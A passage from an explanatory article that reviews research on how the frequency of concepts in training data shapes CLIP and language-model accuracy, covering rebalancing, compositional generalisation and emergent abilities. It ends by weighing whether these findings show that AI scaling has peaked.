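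They also showed that some of the difficulty comes from the name used for a concept. For example, "ATM" is ten times as common as "cash machine" in LAION's captions. When they replaced each class name with its most frequent synonym, without changing the model, average accuracy on eight test sets rose from 62.6% to 66.0%, and on the flower set from 68.0% to 76.6%. The model had evidently learned to recognise some of these things but didn't connect them well with the rarer name. A low score on a rare class name can therefore underestimate what the model has learned about the images.

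In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP with ordinary classifiers, which learn from a fixed list of labels. CLIP's accuracy on a class depended less on how often the class appeared in the training data, and the dependence weakened as the training set grew. The figures from Udandarao and colleagues fit this pattern. Going from 1–10 examples of a concept to 1,000–10,000 raises accuracy by 27.3 points for a ViT-B/16 model trained on CC-3M, but by only 18.6 points for one trained on LAION-400M.

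Wen and colleagues traced part of this advantage to how CLIP trains. An ordinary ImageNet classifier chooses among all 1,000 classes at every step, so common classes always compete with rare ones. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in its batch. In their experiments, a batch of 1,024 pairs covered about 600 of the 1,000 classes, and with web data the share would be much smaller. When they made an ordinary classifier choose among a random subset of the classes at each step, its bias towards common classes fell to about that of a CLIP model trained on simple template captions. More descriptive captions reduced CLIP's bias further. The log-linear trend is real, but CLIP handles uneven data better than an ordinary classifier does.

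### Changing the frequencies

To show that frequency affects accuracy, researchers need to change what a model trains on. In *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training*, Ging, Walter and colleagues (2025) did this by running web image searches for 135,000 names of animals, plants, objects and other visible things from the databases Wikidata and WordNet. The resulting dataset, EntityNet, has 33 million images. A ViT-B/32 model trained on it correctly identified 26.1% of images on iNaturalist 2021, a test with 10,000 species, compared with 12.6% for a model trained on the 1.4 billion images of DataComp-1B.

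The model trained on the smaller dataset did worse on broader tests, scoring 61.5% on ImageNet against 69.2% for the larger one. But its advantage on species comes from the pictures of living things. When Ging and colleagues removed those pictures and retrained the model, its accuracy on 200 bird species fell from 79.5% to 6.2%.

They also trained models on random fractions of EntityNet, which reduces the number of examples of every concept by about the same factor.

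| Share of EntityNet | iNaturalist 2021 (10,000 species) | CUB (200 bird species) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 2.8% | 27.4% |
| 1/8 | 7.3% | 47.8% |
| 1/4 | 13.2% | 64.9% |
| 1/2 | 20.1% | 74.1% |
| all | 26.1% | 79.5% |

Each doubling adds between 4.5 and 6.9 points on iNaturalist, so the trend is close to log-linear and much steeper than the one for LAION-400M. On the bird set, the gain per doubling shrinks from 20 points to 5. The gain therefore depends on the test and on how high accuracy already is, and the figure of 6 points per tenfold increase does not apply generally. The models trained on less data also trained for fewer steps, so the effect of the number of images alone is smaller than the table suggests.

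Another approach is to keep the same images but use the rare ones more often. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training*, sorted training images into about 50,000 clusters of similar pictures. If cluster i has cᵢ images and each pass through the data uses T samples in total, the number drawn from that cluster is

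Sᵢ = T × cᵢ^α / Σⱼ cⱼ^α

With α = 1, this is ordinary random sampling, so a cluster of a million images supplies 1,000 times as many samples as a cluster of a thousand. With α = 0, all clusters supply the same number. The best value in their tests was 0.2, at which the larger cluster supplies about four times as many samples as the smaller one. Small clusters can supply more samples than they have images, so some images are repeated.

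This method raised the "Let It Wag!" score of a ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION-400M from 31.9% to 42.1%, and its ImageNet score from 59.8% to 65.0%, compared with a model trained on a random sample for the same number of steps. When training on DataComp-DFN, the "Let It Wag!" score rose from 35.5% to 46.5%. Part of that gain came from drawing a fresh sample on each pass, but rebalancing alone brought the score to 43.7%.

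This is good evidence that accuracy is lower on rare concepts partly because they make up such a small share of training. It also counts against a strict reading of "determines", because accuracy on rare concepts rose by ten points or more without any new pictures of them. However, rebalancing can also lower accuracy. On DataComp-DFN, it raised accuracy on the bird set from 50.7% to 65.2% but lowered accuracy on a set of car models from 83.7% to 74.7%.

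Members of the original group took up the same idea in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* (Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026). They labelled 128 million image-caption pairs with the concepts they contain, so that a training program can choose the mix of concepts in each batch. One version aims for as many different concepts as possible, and they report strong results with it on tests of rare concepts. Developers of newer systems that combine images and text also rebalance their data. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), for example, describes a training set of 85 million images built by giving more weight to images of rare concepts.

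Rebalancing has not closed the accuracy gap between "Let It Wag!" and ImageNet. The best model that Liang and colleagues trained scored 52.0% on "Let It Wag!" and 72.6% on ImageNet. It used about 3% of the training compute of OpenAI's CLIP with the same encoder, which scored 37.9% on "Let It Wag!".

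## Do these results show that scaling cannot produce new abilities?

Some readers took the log-linear trend that Udandarao and colleagues reported as evidence that AI in general could not improve much further. In *Breaking news: Scaling will never get us to AGI*, Gary Marcus cited the result in support of his argument, which he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the space around their training examples. He expected diminishing returns from scaling, and he expected the demand for data to eventually exceed the supply. He thought reaching AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task) would take other approaches.

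The YouTube channel Computerphile covered the paper in a video called "Has Generative AI Already Peaked?" and referred in the video's description to diminishing returns from ever larger models. One forum commenter greatly lowered their estimates of how soon AI's risks and benefits would arrive, partly because of this paper.

Udandarao and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion, that CLIP and similar models do not show true zero-shot generalisation and that the key to it "remains to be found". They made no forecast for AI as a whole. The video's description also confuses two kinds of scaling. The log-linear trend concerns the number of examples of a concept, not the size of the model, and larger models did better on rare concepts.

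In a discussion of the video *Has Generative AI Already Peaked* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the finding might apply only to CLIP, whose contrastive training has known flaws. That objection overlooks the study's image generators, though the evidence on them is weaker. Another commenter argued that AI agents could improve a lot without much better underlying models, by checking their own work and making several attempts.

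The trend would imply a limit on AI only under four assumptions, none of which is well supported. They are that models can't handle new things by combining familiar ones, that steady average improvement rules out sudden new abilities, that other kinds of AI follow the same curve, and that training methods stay the same.

### Combining familiar objects

If CLIP needed separate examples of every combination of objects, no web crawl would be large enough. A list of 945 objects contains about 446,000 pairs and 140 million groups of three.

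In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues tested whether CLIP needs such examples, using 945 nouns from two standard sets of captioned photographs. Each model searched for the photograph that matched a caption, or the caption that matched a photograph, and succeeded if the right match was among its top ten results. The researchers used the counting method from the frequency study to pick out test items whose objects all appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. Depending on the training set, 17% to 44% of the caption searches met this condition.

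The 11 CLIP models found photographs about as well for these new combinations as for familiar ones. Finding captions was slightly harder for new combinations. In both directions, success rose steadily with the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. For an item with n objects, this is

f_avg = (f(o₁) × f(o₂) × … × f(oₙ))^(1/n)

where f(o) is the number of training examples of object o. If one object has 100 examples and the other has 10,000, the geometric mean is 1,000. The researchers chose this average because a model that recognises each object independently will recognise both with a probability equal to the product of the two separate probabilities. Poor knowledge of one object therefore limits the result for the pair. In this example, we could raise the mean to about 3,200 by adding 900 examples of the rare object or 90,000 of the common one.

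So CLIP doesn't need examples of every combination, but it does still need examples of every object, and rare objects remain the bottleneck.

The test has several limits. It covers only objects, and Wiedemer and colleagues warn that harder cases, such as working out which colour belongs to which of several objects, may not follow the same pattern. When a combination has three or more objects, some of them may have appeared together in the training data. The count would also miss a photograph of a dog on a skateboard if the caption mentioned only the dog. A model can sometimes find the right photograph by recognising just one of the objects, if few other photographs in the test set show it.

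### Objects in unusual company

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They measured how strongly two words go together in the captions of LAION-400M, using *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a) is the probability that a caption contains word a, and p(a, b) is the probability that it contains both words. If two words each appear in 1% of captions, we would expect them to appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they appear together in 0.1%, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is log 10. Dividing by the individual probabilities separates the effect of an unusual pairing from that of a rare word.

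Qu and Xie then generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with something else, and had a ViT-B/32 model identify the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points lower on the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. When they averaged PMI over all word pairs in the caption used to generate each image, the gap was 18 points and the correlation 0.99.

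The correlation of 0.99 must describe averages over groups of images, since a single image is either right or wrong. It shows that the trend is very regular but doesn't measure the size of the effect. The 14-point gap means that the model kept about 70% of its accuracy on the most unusual pairs. Larger models hardly narrowed the gap, which was 14.8 points for the smallest of four models and 13.4 for the largest.

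The two studies differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement. In retrieval, the caption can mention several objects, and each helps to find the match. In Qu and Xie's test, the correct class description names only one object, so the other object in the picture is either a clue or a distraction. For example, a dustpan makes a broom easier to guess. Part of the gap may therefore come from helpful clues in the familiar pairs rather than from a failure to handle unfamiliar ones.

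Retrieval is also a more lenient measure, because a correct result anywhere in the top ten counts. Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs, while Qu and Xie used generated images, which may show unusual pairs badly.

Qu and Xie partly dealt with this last problem by pasting small pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photographs. Accuracy still differed by 10 points between the lowest and highest PMI, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.75. Fine-tuning CLIP on photographs edited this way cut the gap to 1 point but made little difference on the generated images.

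CLIP can evidently recognise familiar objects in new combinations, though somewhat less accurately when the combination is unusual. This limits the model, but much less than needing new data for every pair would.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so it cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of multi-digit addition. GPT-3 language models with up to 13 billion parameters (the values a model adjusts during training) did little better than chance, and performance jumped above that size.

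Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that sudden jumps in ability as models grow come from how researchers measure performance. Suppose a model is adding numbers, and its five-digit answer counts only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises gradually from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, which looks like a sudden ability to add.

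The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that this work doesn't explain how to predict which measures will show a jump, or when, so the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

*Visual Data-Type Understanding Does Not Emerge from Scaling Vision-Language Models* (Udandarao, Burg and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Bethge's group, tested whether image-text models could identify the style or alteration of an animal picture, such as a cartoon, a blur or a rotation. It covered 27 of these "data-types" and 39 models with between 100 million and 80 billion parameters. The score for each type was the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

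The best CLIP-style model averaged 0.47 on generated pictures and 0.50 on natural ones. The best model built on a large language model reached only 0.22 and 0.25, although many models of that type were far larger. The models averaged 0.89 at identifying the animal in the generated pictures. Within each family, larger models did only slightly better. The researchers estimated that models of these kinds would need more than a trillion parameters to reach 0.7.

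The training data seems to explain much of the weakness. Models were better at identifying image types that are common in the LAION-2B training set, such as cartoons and pencil sketches, than rare ones such as rotated pictures. The rank correlation between how common a type was and how well models identified it was 0.56 on the generated pictures.

Udandarao, Burg and colleagues then fine-tuned a CLIP model on captioned examples of eight types. Its score on those eight rose from 0.45 to 0.67 on the generated pictures, and to 0.78 when they left the image encoder unchanged. Since the image vectors stayed the same in the second case, they must already have held much of the necessary information, which the model had not learned to connect with the right words. The score on the other 19 types barely changed (0.46 to 0.47).

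This is a good example of suitable training data producing an ability that more parameters had not. But it covers only one ability in models from 2023, so it can't show that scaling never produces new abilities.

### A smooth average can hide sudden learning

Average accuracy can rise steadily with the number of examples even if a model learns each concept suddenly, provided that different concepts need different numbers of examples. The log-linear trend therefore does not establish that learning is gradual.

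For example, suppose a model recognises no pictures of a concept until it has trained on a certain number of examples, and recognises all of them after that. Suppose also that this threshold ranges from 10 to 100,000 examples across concepts, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A quarter of the concepts then have a threshold between 10 and 100, another quarter between 100 and 1,000, and so on. The table uses invented numbers to compare this with gradual learning.

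| Examples of each concept | Sudden learning: share of concepts learned | Gradual learning: accuracy on every concept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 25% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

In general, if the thresholds run from t₁ to t₂, the share of concepts learned from f examples each is

share learned = log(f / t₁) / log(t₂ / t₁)

This is a straight line when we plot it against the logarithm of f. Average accuracy is the same in both columns, although with sudden learning each concept jumps from 0% to 100%. The graphs in the frequency study show only averages, so we can't tell from them which kind of learning took place. To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of examples of single concepts and retrain the model each time.

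The graphs also compare different concepts within one model. Emergence concerns the difference between smaller and larger models, so the log-linear trend neither proves nor refutes it.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, developed a full theory along these lines. They assume that knowledge consists of separate skills, which a network either has or lacks, and that some skills are useful far more often than others. The k-th most common skill is relevant to a share of the training examples proportional to k^−(α+1), where α sets how quickly the skills become rarer. A network learns a skill once the data contains at least τ examples that use it. With D training examples, the number of skills it learns is

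n ∝ (D / τ)^(1/(α+1))

They tested the theory by training small networks on 500 artificial subtasks, with α = 0.4. On these assumptions, ten times as much data should let a network learn about five times as many subtasks and roughly halve its average error. The networks did learn individual subtasks suddenly, more or less in order of frequency, while the average error fell smoothly.

If all of CLIP's concepts had the same threshold, as skills do in this theory, a graph of accuracy against frequency would show a single step instead of a slope. CLIP could learn each concept suddenly and still show a slope only if some concepts needed far more examples than others. That is plausible, since a sparrow is harder to tell from other birds than a giraffe is from other animals.

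The evidence from real language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues examined models of different sizes and found that some words abruptly became easy to predict at a particular size, but for most words prediction improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting these words depends on many skills at once. That explanation would fit their theory, but the pattern is hard to distinguish from gradual learning.

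### Frequency effects in language models

Language models also do better on things that appear often in their training data, as Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2023 in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. A 2026 survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describes persistent failures on rare knowledge even though scaling has improved average performance.

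In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) measured the effect in nanochat, a family of small language models with public training data. They searched the 97 million training documents for passages that answer each question in two standard sets. The models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 such documents as on questions with one to five. On the set drawn from Google queries, one of these models answered 19.6% of questions correctly when the researchers had found at least one document with the answer, and 0.8% when they had found none.

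Giving that model a passage containing the answer raised its accuracy on the second group from 22% to 48%, by a slightly more lenient measure. It also made accuracy depend less on frequency, so a system that can look things up is less limited by what it has memorised.

The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no frequency effect. Gu and colleagues suggest that these models are too small to memorise facts. But the models scored only about 2% even when given the passage, so they were probably poor at answering questions in general.

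Frequency does not fully determine what a language model knows either. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts during training and found that a model learned some facts that had appeared only 1 to 10 times and forgot some that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

These studies are about facts, where we should expect frequency to matter most. A model can't work out which actor plays a minor part in a soap opera, so the name has to be in its training data. Addition, by contrast, follows a rule. As Michaud and colleagues point out, memorising sums becomes very inefficient once the numbers are large. A model that learns the rule can add numbers that never appeared together in its training data, so poor recall of rare facts is weak evidence that models can't acquire such abilities.

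### AI progress since 2024

Generative AI had not peaked in 2024. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Nobody had found a disproof before, so the model's training data can't have contained one, although the model may have combined known techniques.

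A forecast based on the frequency curve also leaves out improvements in training methods, because the curve describes a fixed method. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Even with CLIP, Liang and colleagues raised accuracy on rare concepts by about ten points just by using the existing pictures of them more often.

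Marcus did call for new approaches, and whether these advances count depends on how different an approach has to be. The advances don't show that CLIP's frequency curve was wrong, because they came from systems that are not CLIP models. To find out whether a similar curve applies to those systems, researchers would need to count concepts in their training data, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not released.
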